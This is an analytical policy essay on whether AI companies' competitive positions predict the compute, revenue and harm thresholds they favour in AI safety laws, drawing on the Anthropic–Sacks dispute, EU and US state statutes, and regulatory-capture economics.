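# How actors' capability positions predict which AI risk definitions they favor

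## Capability positions, risk definitions and the thresholds in force

Laws on advanced artificial intelligence cover only the models, developers and harms that legislators think dangerous enough to regulate. The part of a law that specifies these is its risk definition. Companies and governments argue over these definitions, often while building AI models of their own. An actor's capability position, meaning how far its best models are ahead of or behind its rivals' at a given date, may therefore predict which definition it will ask for.

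On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft federal AI safety bill that Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, had been circulating in Congress, as Hashim recounted in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026). The draft treated a model as "frontier", roughly at the leading edge of its time, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a count of arithmetic steps. The next day David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had advised the Trump administration on AI, objected to that threshold. He allowed that some of the bill's ideas could suit true frontier companies, but wrote that the draft would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", in a post that 24/7 Wall St. reprinted in *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). By 30 November he was arguing more specifically that leading models now take about 10^27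 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold, and that smaller firms would find the costs harder to absorb than rich laboratories would, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

A company has reason to care where a compute threshold is set. Suppose its largest model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train. A threshold of 10^25 would require it to test the model for dangerous abilities, publish reports and give outside evaluators access, while a threshold of 10^26 would require none of this. A competitor with models near 10^27 would have these duties under either threshold, but it may still have a view on whether the smaller firm should have them too.

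### Counting FLOP

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication inside a chip. Training compute is the total number of such steps that a developer spends on making a model. (FLOPS with a capital S usually means operations per second, the speed of a chip. The thresholds in AI law use the total.)

Two numbers are enough for a decent estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

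Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. For each token, running the model forward takes about 2 operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how each parameter should change takes about 4 more, which gives the factor of 6.

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024 as an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download and run its trained parameters. Meta trained the model's 405 billion parameters on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training compute was roughly 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is nearly four times a 10^25 FLOP threshold and well short of a 10^26 FLOP threshold. To reach 10^26 FLOP at the same size, Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens. Training an 8-billion-parameter model, small enough to run on a good laptop, on 15 trillion tokens takes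 about 7 × 10^23 FLOP.

Some models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, and the formula should count only that fraction. The formula also leaves out the reinforcement learning (training by reward) that developers add after the main run, although American state legislators count it towards their thresholds. The leading companies seldom publish either input, so a figure like Sacks's 10^27 is accurate only to about an order of magnitude.

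### Which models, which developers, which harms

A full risk definition has a model test, such as a compute threshold, a developer test and a list of harms. Anthropic (2026) proposed all three in its *Advanced AI Framework* of June. The model test is more than 10^25 FLOP of training compute. The developer test is more than $500 million a year in revenue from AI, or more than $1 billion a year in spending on AI research and development. A developer has duties only if it meets both tests. The harms are biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up any of these.

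*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, describing the October draft as a translation of the framework's ideas into legislative language. If the draft kept the money test, a start-up with small revenue and a modest research budget would have no obligations under it, however much compute it used. Sacks's objection would then depend mostly on his word "eventually". As start-ups grow and compute gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more of them every year.

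Compute and money tests are both floors, so a company can propose one that exempts itself and binds larger rivals, but not one that binds only smaller rivals. A company at 3 × 10^25 FLOP, for example, can ask for a floor of 10^26, which exempts it and binds the leaders. A leader at 10^27 cannot propose a compute floor that binds the smaller company without also binding itself, so it can choose only how many other companies the rule covers.

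A leader could still gain indirectly from a low floor. If compliance costs $5 million a year (an invented figure), a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.05% of its revenue on it, while a company with $50 million spends 10%. Economists use the term "raising rivals' costs" when a company gains from a rule because it burdens competitors more, which is roughly what Sacks alleges. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already described the company's intentions in the opposite terms. In a post that appears in Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic tries "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies". A definition that binds its own proposer fits both accounts, so the text of a threshold isn't enough to determine which is right.

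The developer test leaves more room for tailoring, because drafters can choose which money to count. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) counts the gross revenue of a developer and its affiliates from any source, while Anthropic would count either AI revenue or research spending. A retailer with $50 billion in sales that trains one very large model and earns almost nothing from it would meet California's revenue threshold, but would meet Anthropic's test only if it spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A young laboratory with $100 million in revenue and a $2 billion research budget would fall below California's threshold but meet Anthropic's test.

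An actor can use the list of harms to target particular products more precisely than it could with a floor. All the American state bills that CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and serious crimes that an AI commits with little human control. The EU's regulators add societal risks such as large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. Counting manipulation would tend to burden a developer whose models run inside a social network and hardly affect one that sells a coding tool. Counting only cyberattacks would tend to have the opposite effect. An actor can therefore support a strict law with little burden to itself if the listed harms come mainly from others' products.

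### Who is ahead

Testing whether position predicts definition requires some way of measuring position, and there are at least four in common use.

A benchmark index averages a model's scores on many standard tests. It comes closest to measuring capability itself, but it depends on the choice of tests and usually includes only models that outsiders can use. Release lag is the time a follower takes to match what a leader has released. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, includes a lag in its definition of a frontier model, which must outperform all others "that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months" (quoted in Rijo, *Explaining frontier model*, 2026). So a developer whose best model only equals one that a rival widely deployed more than a year ago has no frontier model, regardless of what it spent. Training compute measures an input to capability, and revenue measures commercial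 success.

These measures can rank the same actor differently. A developer with better data or algorithms can get the same scores with less compute. Anthropic concedes in its framework that the FLOP needed to train a dangerous model may fall over time, and suggests that a capability-based threshold may then make sense. A conglomerate can have vast revenue and a mediocre model. A developer can also hold back its best work. A ranking of publicly available models would have missed Anthropic's Mythos, whose release the company restricted in April 2026. CSIS noted the model's reported ability to find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own.

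For most purposes here, benchmark scores and release lag are better measures of capability position than compute and revenue, because legislators also use compute and revenue to set the thresholds. Using them to measure position as well would make the analysis nearly circular. A finding that companies with low revenue favor high revenue thresholds would show that companies like exemptions, but it would be little evidence of how their position in the race affects the definitions they favor.

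In December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google fairly clearly have the strongest publicly available models. The best open-weight models are Chinese and are some months behind. Other American developers, including Meta, Microsoft and xAI, rank below the top three, in an order that varies by measure and month. Among states, the United States therefore leads and China follows closely, while no European developer is at the front. According to CSIS, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release.

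### The definitions in force

This report relies mainly on five definitions, two from the European Union and three from American states. The EU's AI Act sets duties for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and heavier duties for those with systemic risk, its term for large-scale harm from the most capable of them. It does not use the word "frontier". The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 use 10^23 FLOP as the sign of a general-purpose model, and Article 51(2) of the Act sets the presumption of systemic risk at 10^25 FLOP, as Rijo explains.

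The American figures come mostly from the California statute, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amends the RAISE Act, and, for the harms in Illinois, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* confirms the 10^26 threshold in the enacted Illinois law. The $500 million test appears in an earlier text of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the enacted thresholds as closely tracking California's and New York's.

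| Definition | Which models | Which developers | Which harms | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: general-purpose AI model | Above 10^23 FLOP and able to generate text, images or video (an indicator in guidelines) | Any size | No harm test | In effect |
| EU: systemic risk | Above 10^25 FLOP, by presumption; the Commission can designate smaller models | Any size | Broad: includes manipulation, rights violations, infrastructure disruption and environmental harm | In effect |
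| California: SB 53 | Above 10^26 FLOP, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Some duties for all frontier developers; the heaviest above $500 million in annual gross revenue | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident of a listed kind | In effect |
| New York: RAISE Act, as amended | Same as California | Same $500 million line | Close to California's | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
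| Illinois: SB 315 | Same as California | Same $500 million line | Same as California's | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 2028 |

The start date for New York comes from IRMI, an insurance publisher.

Llama 3.1 405B was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European compute threshold and below the American ones. European law therefore presumes that it poses systemic risk, but it is not a frontier model under the laws of California, New York and Illinois. A provider can try to rebut the European presumption by showing that its model lacks the capabilities in question, while the American thresholds are simple cut-offs.

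California imposes some duties on developers that fall below its $500 million revenue threshold. If such a developer trains a model above 10^26 FLOP, it must publish a basic transparency report, report critical safety incidents and refrain from misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Developers above the revenue threshold must also write, publish and follow a full safety framework. Under Anthropic's proposal, the smaller developer would have no duties unless it spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

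California's legislators were also unusually frank about capability position. They wrote in the statute's opening findings that the law should track the frontier "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". In a later finding they accepted that these companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risk too, and that new legislation may then be needed. An actor's capability position is therefore part of the rule's stated purpose, and a company behind the frontier that favours a 10^26 threshold can quote the statute in support. This makes the company's motive harder to judge, because its self-interest and the legislature's reasoning both support the same threshold.

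The three state laws also use nearly the same definition, so treating a company's support for each law as a separate piece of evidence would count much the same evidence three times.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The claim that position predicts definition is about correlation, and it is true if knowing an actor's position in the race lets an observer guess its favoured definition better than chance. To test this, the observer has to state the expected direction beforehand. That is simple for laggards, which should want high thresholds, but not for leaders. Self-interest could lead leaders to ask for a high threshold, hoping for light duties that few companies share, or for a low one that burdens the firms behind them. If both count as confirmation, leaders' choices can't disprove the claim.

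To say that an actor's capability position causes it to favor a particular risk definition is a stronger claim. It means that the same actor, with the same beliefs and products, would have favored a different definition had it been elsewhere in the race. This is hard to establish for an actor like Anthropic, which is at the front, wants federal regulation, and has a chief executive who warns of biological attacks and loss of human control. Its position could explain its proposals, but so could those fears. The most useful evidence would come from actors whose position changed while their beliefs and business stayed much the same, and there may not be many of those.

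The claim that a definition harms rivals is about a rule's effects once it is in force. Supporting it requires evidence of which firms the rule covers, what compliance costs them, and how much of that they would have spent anyway. The motive behind the rule is irrelevant to this claim. Sacks could be right that a 10^25 threshold would hurt small developers even if Anthropic proposed it out of sincere alarm, and a company that wanted to cripple its competitors could draft a rule that costs them almost nothing.

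## The view that definitions follow competitive interest

On one view, companies and governments favor whichever risk definition benefits them most. Economists developed the reasoning behind this view by studying the trucking, oil and liquor industries, long before anyone applied it to AI.

Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, argued that industries as a rule acquire their own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily" for their benefit. The American oil industry, for example, had won import quotas that cost the public about $5 billion a year in higher prices, though half that sum in cash would have suited it equally well. In Stigler's view, it hadn't asked for the cash because an industry has to share a subsidy with every newcomer the subsidy attracts, whereas a limit on entry keeps newcomers out. He therefore expected any industry with enough political power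 to seek control over entry.

Stigler's closest parallel to an AI threshold is the limits that American states set on truck weights in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railroads. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of only 7,000 pounds on trucks that served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with trains, but 14,000 pounds on trucks that served just one. Stigler then compared the limits in 48 states. He expected higher limits where farmers owned many trucks, where rail hauls were long (trucks mostly threatened the railroads on short ones) and where roads were good. All three expectations held, and the three factors together explained about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. But private interest doesn't explain the whole pattern, because states with weak roads also had a public reason to keep heavy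 trucks from damaging them.

Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, although readers now associate the two. An essay in ProMarket, written for the article's fiftieth anniversary, lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarizes the economist Sam Peltzman's milder view that rules can do good on balance and still favor large firms. For example, an established company can prove that a new drug is safe more easily than a small one can, and the costs of the 2010 Dodd-Frank banking reforms led many smaller banks to exit.

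In *Bootleggers and Baptists*, Yandle (1983) added an account of how such rules win public support. As a government economist reviewing proposed regulations in the 1970s, he was surprised that some companies feared he would succeed in removing costly rules. He compared them to bootleggers, who gained when Sunday closing laws shut legal bars. Baptists campaigned for the same laws on moral grounds, and regulators were content because the laws were easy to administer. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, has applied the comparison to AI.

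The Baptists in Yandle's theory were sincere, so evidence that people who warn about AI are sincere doesn't refute the theory. Someone else may be profiting from their sincerity. But Yandle's moralists and profiteers were different people, while the AI version of the theory often treats one company as both.

### When a leader gains from a rule that binds it

A company that supports a rule binding itself needs some way to come out ahead. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, worked out when it can. They modeled a dominant firm that sets the market price and a fringe of small rivals, each of which keeps producing until one more unit would cost as much as it sells for. If a rule raises the cost of that extra unit (the marginal cost), the small firms sell less and the dominant firm can charge more for the same output. It is sure to gain if

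rise in the price it can charge > rise in its own average cost

How far the price can rise depends on the market. Write σ for the dominant firm's market share, ε for how strongly customers respond to price, and ε_s for how strongly the small firms' output responds to it. The model then implies

price rise = rise in rivals' marginal cost × (1 − σ)ε_s / [(1 − σ)ε_s + ε]

If the dominant firm's share is 60%, ε is 1 and ε_s is 2 (all invented values), the fraction is 0.8/1.8, or about 0.44. A rule that adds $1 to rivals' marginal cost then lets the dominant firm charge about 44 cents more, and the firm profits if its own average cost rises by less than that. Salop and Scheffman thought this could be cheap to arrange. Their example was a mandatory product standard that shuts out rivals while being "virtually costless to the predator".

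Frontier AI laws mostly impose fixed costs. A safety framework or an audit costs a developer roughly the same whether it has a thousand customers or a million. Hviid and Olczak observe in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* that the theory of raising rivals' costs has traditionally dealt with variable costs, which rise with output. A fixed cost doesn't change what it costs a rival to serve one more customer, so it gives the rival no immediate reason to sell less. It helps the leader only if it makes the rival leave the market, stay out, or hold back in some other way, such as training a smaller model to stay below the threshold.

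Suppose, then, that a rule costs every covered developer $5 million a year. A follower has $50 million in revenue and $4 million in profit. If it closed, enough of its customers would move to the leader to bring the leader $10 million a year in extra profit. The leader gains if

profit won from weakened rivals > its own added compliance cost

All the figures in the table are invented, in millions of dollars a year.

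| Case | What the follower does | Profit the leader wins | Leader's added cost | Leader's net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule covers both; follower earned 4 | Closes, since it would lose 1 | 10 | 5 | +5 |
| Rule covers both; follower earned 8 | Stays, and earns 3 | 0 | 5 | −5 |
| Revenue test exempts the follower, which earned 4 | Stays, and earns 4 | 0 | 5 | −5 |
| Rule covers both; follower earned 4; leader already does 4 worth of the work | Closes | 10 | 1 | +9 |
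| Revenue test exempts the follower; leader already does 4 worth of the work | Stays, and earns 4 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The exemption turns the leader's gain of $5 million into a loss of $5 million. The same happens if the follower is financially stronger, because it pays the cost and keeps competing. So a leader can't profit from a fixed cost merely because the cost is a larger share of its rival's revenue than of its own. At least one rival must be financially weak enough that the cost changes its behavior.

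The number of leaders also matters. If three leaders split the departing customers equally, each gains about $3.3 million but pays $5 million, so all three are worse off. They would all still come out ahead if each was already doing most of the required work.

The example leaves out the effect on prices, which is probably the best argument for the view. Cheap rivals, especially free open-weight models, limit what a leader can charge all its customers. If a leader with $10 billion in revenue could raise its prices by 0.1% without losing sales, it would earn another $10 million. At that scale, even slightly weaker competition could cover a lot of compliance costs.

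### Which definitions the view predicts

These calculations help with the problem that a leader's self-interest seemed able to explain a preference for either a high threshold or a low one. An observer who estimates the leader's added cost and the number of rivals the rule would weaken can predict which threshold the leader should prefer.

A leader should favor duties that it already performs but that are expensive for others, and a threshold low enough to cover its close followers. It should resist exemptions for those followers but can accept them for firms too small to affect its prices. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that dominant technology companies behave much like this, presenting their internal practices as "best practices" while knowing that competitors with fewer resources or different designs will struggle to follow them.

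A follower should want a threshold just above its own largest model, and should ask to raise it as its models grow. It could also propose rules that would fall mainly on leaders, such as a duty to report on powerful models that a developer uses internally but hasn't released.

Leaders have a similar option, because a rule about a product's features, unlike a compute or revenue threshold, can restrict small developers but not large ones. A law that treated releasing a model's weights as inherently dangerous would burden developers that publish their weights, but not a leader that keeps its weights private. The view therefore predicts that companies with closed models will be more willing than others to describe open weights as a risk.

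### The charge against Anthropic

Sacks made this charge against Anthropic on 14 October 2025, while he was the White House's AI adviser. Replying to a post by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, he wrote that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Anthropic had recently supported California's SB 53.

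Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder. He said that Anthropic would have preferred a single federal standard but had backed the state law because Congress was slow, and that simple rules with thresholds protecting start-ups could benefit "the entire ecosystem". Amodei expanded on this defense in August 2026, after Sacks repeated the charge on the podcast he co-hosts. According to Fortune, Amodei said that many of the rules Anthropic had favored exempted companies below some level of revenue or spending on training, or applied only to cutting-edge models.

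The reply matters to the theory because exempting followers reverses the leader's gain in the worked example. It is a good answer for small start-ups but a weaker one for the companies just behind the leaders, such as Meta and Microsoft, which are presumably too large for any of these exemptions. Companies of that size are also unlikely, though, to leave the market over the cost of an audit.

Stigler's theory gives another reason for caution about treating the exemptions as evidence of good intentions. He noted that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market, and tend to get favorable terms when government hands out benefits. Under the oil import quotas, for example, the smallest refiners received rights equal to 11.4% of their daily input, while the largest received 3.8%. A leading firm that wants a law passed may therefore have to exempt small firms whatever its motives.

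Sacks's later objection to the 10^25 threshold concerned start-ups that would eventually outgrow such exemptions. For a start-up that has just reached $500 million in revenue, the hypothetical $5 million is 1% of revenue, which is a nuisance but unlikely to put it out of business.

The complaint on behalf of open-weight developers fits the theory better. In July 2026 Sacks objected to labeling Chinese open-weight models as tainted by intellectual property theft. He said this would "put a dagger through the heart" of American open-source development, and that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition". ChinaTechNews.com's *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) gives his examples, the American start-ups Thinking Machines and Cursor, which both built on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. A rule that discouraged building on such models would raise these companies' costs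 without affecting developers of closed models, and no revenue exemption would help them if the model they relied on became unusable. According to Fortune, Amodei thinks rules should "leave room for open-weights models" while addressing their specific risks, though whether a given rule does so would depend on its text.

Sacks is a venture capitalist, and a high threshold suits people who invest in start-ups. If definitions follow competitive interest, his presumably do too. His preferred alternative fits that view less well. In September 2026 he told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without asking for anything in return, and argued for product liability over an approval regime, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Liability for harm doesn't require a definition of a frontier model, and it can fall on a start-up as easily as on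 a leading developer.

### How industry influence works

People who study AI policy have mostly worried that companies will seek weaker rules than the public needs, whereas Anthropic is accused of seeking stricter ones. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 policy experts in January and February 2024, none of whom then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Most feared that industry influence would produce weak regulation or none. One described companies trying to narrow the EU AI Act by raising its compute threshold and widening its exemption for open-source models. Only three of the 17 discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and two of them doubted that it was happening.

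Only one of their reasons is still plausible. One said that AI companies weren't trying to build regulatory barriers because they had yet to commercialize their products successfully. That is no longer true, as Fortune cites a report in August 2026 that Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year. The other thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant beside "billion-dollar training runs". This is still plausible for a company that pays for such a run, since $5 million is half a percent of $1 billion, but it doesn't apply to a company that builds on someone else's open-weight model and never pays for the original training.

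The interviews are more useful on how companies exert influence. Fifteen of the 17 experts named agenda-setting, or influencing which problems and solutions policymakers consider. Thirteen named direct advocacy, ten named funding and steering academic research, and nine named controlling information that governments lack. Agenda-setting can shape a risk definition without anyone lobbying for a particular number. Some interviewees worried that companies' voluntary safety policies, including one that Anthropic published in 2023, were becoming the starting point for regulation. Another suggested that large companies may want to make their existing practices law so that competitors must match them, which is the fourth case in the table.

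Most of the interviewees did not think American AI policy had been captured. Wei and colleagues also questioned the sincerity of some accusations of capture, citing statements by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and prominent advocates of open models, among others. The interviews collected only seventeen opinions, in early 2024, before any of these governments was enforcing rules on general-purpose AI, so they can't establish how often companies do any of this.

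Press coverage gives a similar impression. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, coded 100 news articles and found 249 instances of what they count as mechanisms of capture. The three arguments that most often accompanied them all favored less regulation, claiming that it stifles innovation, is red tape, and harms the national interest. The study describes what journalists reported and doesn't measure how much capture occurred, but it suggests that competitive interest more often leads companies to resist a definition than to ask for a broad one.

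### What would count as proof

Carpenter and Moss (2014) argue in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that scholars diagnose capture far too easily. Stigler had advised inferring a law's true purpose from who gained by it. They object that nearly every rule benefits somebody, so a search for winners will almost always succeed. They compare such evidence to an argument between a father and son shortly before the father's murder, which would make the son a suspect but would hardly be enough to convict him.

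One of Carpenter and Moss's examples closely resembles the AI dispute. Once large American textile companies had met a workplace standard on cotton dust, they stopped asking for changes to it. The economist W. Kip Viscusi concluded that they now valued the standard as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that the standard could have lasted through inertia, the difficulty of changing American law, or broad public support. A laboratory that supports the testing it already does may likewise want to burden its rivals, or it may have begun the testing because it thought the risk was real.

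Carpenter and Moss argue that anyone who alleges regulatory capture should give an account of the public interest that others could refute, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended the change and did enough to cause an appreciable part of it. New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls this standard exceptionally demanding and notes that even Carpenter and Moss can barely name a case that uncontroversially meets it.

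Sacks's charge of capture falls well short of the three requirements. Nobody has established which compute threshold would best serve the public, and Congress hasn't enacted Anthropic's draft, so there is no federal rule the company could have distorted. His evidence of intent is largely that Anthropic would benefit, and the exemptions make even that doubtful. The claim that definitions follow competitive interest is more modest, because it concerns what actors ask for and could be true of a company that never got its way. Only the requirement about intent applies to it, and a match between a company's interest and its proposal is still weak evidence of intent. In *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2014), Carpenter lists other explanations for such a match, including the possibility that the interests of the public and the industry coincide.

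A fair test therefore requires looking for cases in which an actor's proposal conflicts with its competitive interest. Two such cases would count against the view: a follower asking for a threshold below its own largest model, or a leader asking for expensive duties it didn't yet perform in a law that exempted its nearest rivals. In the leader's case, an observer would first have to check that the law didn't save it money elsewhere, for instance by replacing several state laws with one federal law. The view also predicts that a company's preferred threshold will move when it gains or loses the lead.

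## The view that definitions follow beliefs, products and political setting

A definition can suit a company's competitive interest even if the company chose it for another reason. Its leaders may believe that the most capable models are the dangerous ones. Or the company may want a rule that fits its products, and limit its request to what a particular legislature or agency is likely to accept.

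### Beliefs older than the companies

In early 2015 Sam Altman was running Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, and had not yet co-founded OpenAI. In his blog post *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, he asked governments to regulate its development and proposed that companies periodically show regulators what their systems could do. "Beyond a certain checkpoint", companies might have to work only on computers cut off from any network and submit parts of their code to outside review. Altman thanked several people for reading drafts, especially Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic.

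Eight years later, with OpenAI in the lead, Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the government might require licenses and tests for models "above a threshold of capabilities", according to ABI's *OpenAI CEO calls on Government to Regulate AI*. He had asked for something similar in 2015, when he had no lead to protect, so a leader's wish to keep others out may not explain his position. But he had also hoped in 2015 that regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". He was about to start a laboratory and probably counted himself among the good guys, so he may have expected regulation to favor him even then.

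According to the belief explanation, people who think advanced AI is dangerous found or join companies that take the danger seriously, and those companies ask for rules on the most capable models because they expect the danger to come from them.

The Advocacy Coalition Framework, which Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith created in the 1980s, is a political science theory that works this way. They wanted a more realistic model of people than the rational actors of microeconomics. *The advocacy coalition framework* (Weible and Nohrstedt, 2012) defines an advocacy coalition as a group of actors who share "policy core beliefs" and coordinate their behavior to a nontrivial degree. Officials, companies, scientists and journalists can all belong to the same coalition.

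Policy core beliefs are the middle of three levels. Deep core beliefs sit above them and are general values, such as views on how far the state should restrain markets. Secondary beliefs sit below them and concern narrow matters such as implementation. In AI policy, the belief that the most capable models could cause a catastrophe would belong to the policy core, while a preference for a threshold of 10^25 over 10^26 FLOP would be secondary.

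The framework's proponents expect people to give up secondary beliefs before admitting any weakness in their core beliefs, and expect allies and opponents to stay mostly the same for a decade or so. An actor who believes the law should target the most capable models should therefore keep insisting on that, but bargain readily over the number in a compute threshold. Anthropic's conduct roughly fits this prediction. When it endorsed California's SB 53 in 2025, it called 10^26 FLOP "an acceptable starting point" and warned that some powerful models might not be covered. The following June it proposed 10^25.

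Weible and Nohrstedt report mixed evidence for these predictions, since some coalitions hold together and others lose members. They also recommend studying a policy over ten years or more, but legislators have debated compute thresholds for only about three. Early applications to AI are mostly descriptive. *The dynamics of AI policymaking in the US* identifies two coalitions under the Biden administration, one for minimal regulation and one for stricter controls. Lake (2026), in *What Survives Legalisation?*, finds clusters of belief in a European consultation that cut across types of organization.

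Beliefs may matter more in AI than in Stigler's trucking case, where anyone could weigh a truck. *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy* (2026) notes that even experts understand AI poorly, and argues that people rely on familiar stories about artificial life when deciding how to regulate it.

The framework also describes a "devil shift", the tendency to exaggerate the power and malice of one's opponents. If this is happening in the AI dispute, Sacks's charge that Anthropic is running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy is weaker evidence about Anthropic than it seems, as is any safety advocate's charge that venture capitalists care only about money as evidence about venture capitalists.

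However, the framework probably fits campaign groups better than companies. Its proponents expect leaders of groups with a cause to have less freedom to choose their positions than leaders of groups with a material interest. A campaign group that abandons its position may lose its members, while most of a company's customers won't notice if it does the same. Anthropic belongs partly in both categories because it is a business that many of its staff joined to advance a cause.

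### Why believers exempt small developers

A company that fears AI can still favor exempting small developers. The companies' stated reason is that these developers are unlikely to build anything dangerous. Anthropic described the firms that SB 53 exempts as "less likely to develop powerful models". In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's policy chief, Lehane (2026), wants federal safety requirements for a "handful of well-resourced laboratories" and not for researchers "operating nowhere near the frontier". The reasoning is that dangerous capabilities require a great deal of compute, which is expensive.

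This is a good argument for a compute threshold but a weaker one for an additional money test. A developer that has trained a model above the threshold has already shown it can get the compute, yet Anthropic's framework would exempt it if its revenue and research budget were small. Someone guided only by beliefs about danger would favor dropping the money test, or using it only to lighten the duties, as California does. The money test is easier to explain as a political concession. However, Anthropic's framework also calls for an agency to review the criteria at least once a year.

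Companies also say they want to stop one another from cutting corners. Anthropic argued in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) that a law keeps developers from quietly abandoning their safety commitments later, for instance "as competition intensifies". A sincere believer who doubts that her own company would resist that pressure has a reason to bind it along with its competitors. But the argument works only if the law covers close competitors, and a leader hoping to raise rivals' costs would also want them covered.

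### Beliefs that lead to changing requests

The same belief can lead an actor to request different policies over time. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) explains why Anthropic had until then asked mainly for transparency. In 2023 and 2024, the company thought AI might one day help make biological weapons, but didn't know what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. Amodei feared that early rules would mostly create useless work. Anthropic had seen this problem in its own voluntary safety policy, where he thought 95% of the effort to comply with a fixed list of requirements could easily go to things that mattered very little.

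Amodei then cites Claude Mythos Preview, whose hacking abilities he says proved that models had become strategically important tools. He now wants mandatory outside testing and a government power to block releases, modeled on aviation regulation. OpenAI's Lehane similarly endorsed four more California bills in September 2026, some of which OpenAI had earlier declined to endorse, and attributed the change to "the recent jump in capabilities".

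These accounts are plausible, but they make the belief explanation too flexible. Amodei says the earlier, milder measures "felt like all that was possible". If a mild request is taken as evidence of what was feasible and a strict one as evidence of what the company believes, no request can count against the explanation. Testing it requires evidence of the belief other than the request itself, preferably from before the person had money at stake. Altman's 2015 posts are useful for that reason, but little similar evidence exists.

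### Definitions that fit a product

A company can have an interest in a definition for reasons unrelated to its rivals. A developer that releases open weights can't recall a model or monitor its users, so a rule requiring either would be a serious problem for it even if it had no competitors.

IBM, which sells mainly to other businesses, is an early example. At the hearing where Altman proposed licenses, IBM's Christina Montgomery asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than "regulating the technology itself" (*Testimony of Christina Montgomery, Chief Privacy and Trust Officer, IBM*, 2023). She compared AI to a wrench, which can assemble a desk or an airplane, and noted that the rules for desks and airplanes depend on how they are used. Her proposal would apply the strictest rules to uses such as decisions on credit, housing or employment.

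Competitive interest doesn't explain this very well. IBM was behind OpenAI, and a license for models above a high capability threshold would presumably have burdened OpenAI but not IBM. If IBM had cared only about its rank, it should have welcomed the idea, but Montgomery said that regulating AI apart from its applications would be "a serious error". IBM may have feared that licensing would eventually reach its own models. The product explanation is also incomplete, because rules on credit and hiring would fall on some of IBM's own customers.

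Microsoft rents out cloud computing, and its 2023 proposals reflected that. In *Governing AI*, Microsoft argued that the law should give different duties to each layer of the technology, including data centers, models and applications. It wanted AI systems that control critical infrastructure, such as power grids, to run only in licensed data centers, whose operators would provide a second layer of protection if the application's own safeguards failed. Microsoft added that a power company could build and license its own facility, but many would presumably rent space in someone else's. The proposal would therefore have given cloud companies new duties and probably new business. Smaller cloud companies might have struggled to get a license, so the proposal may also have served Microsoft's competitive interest.

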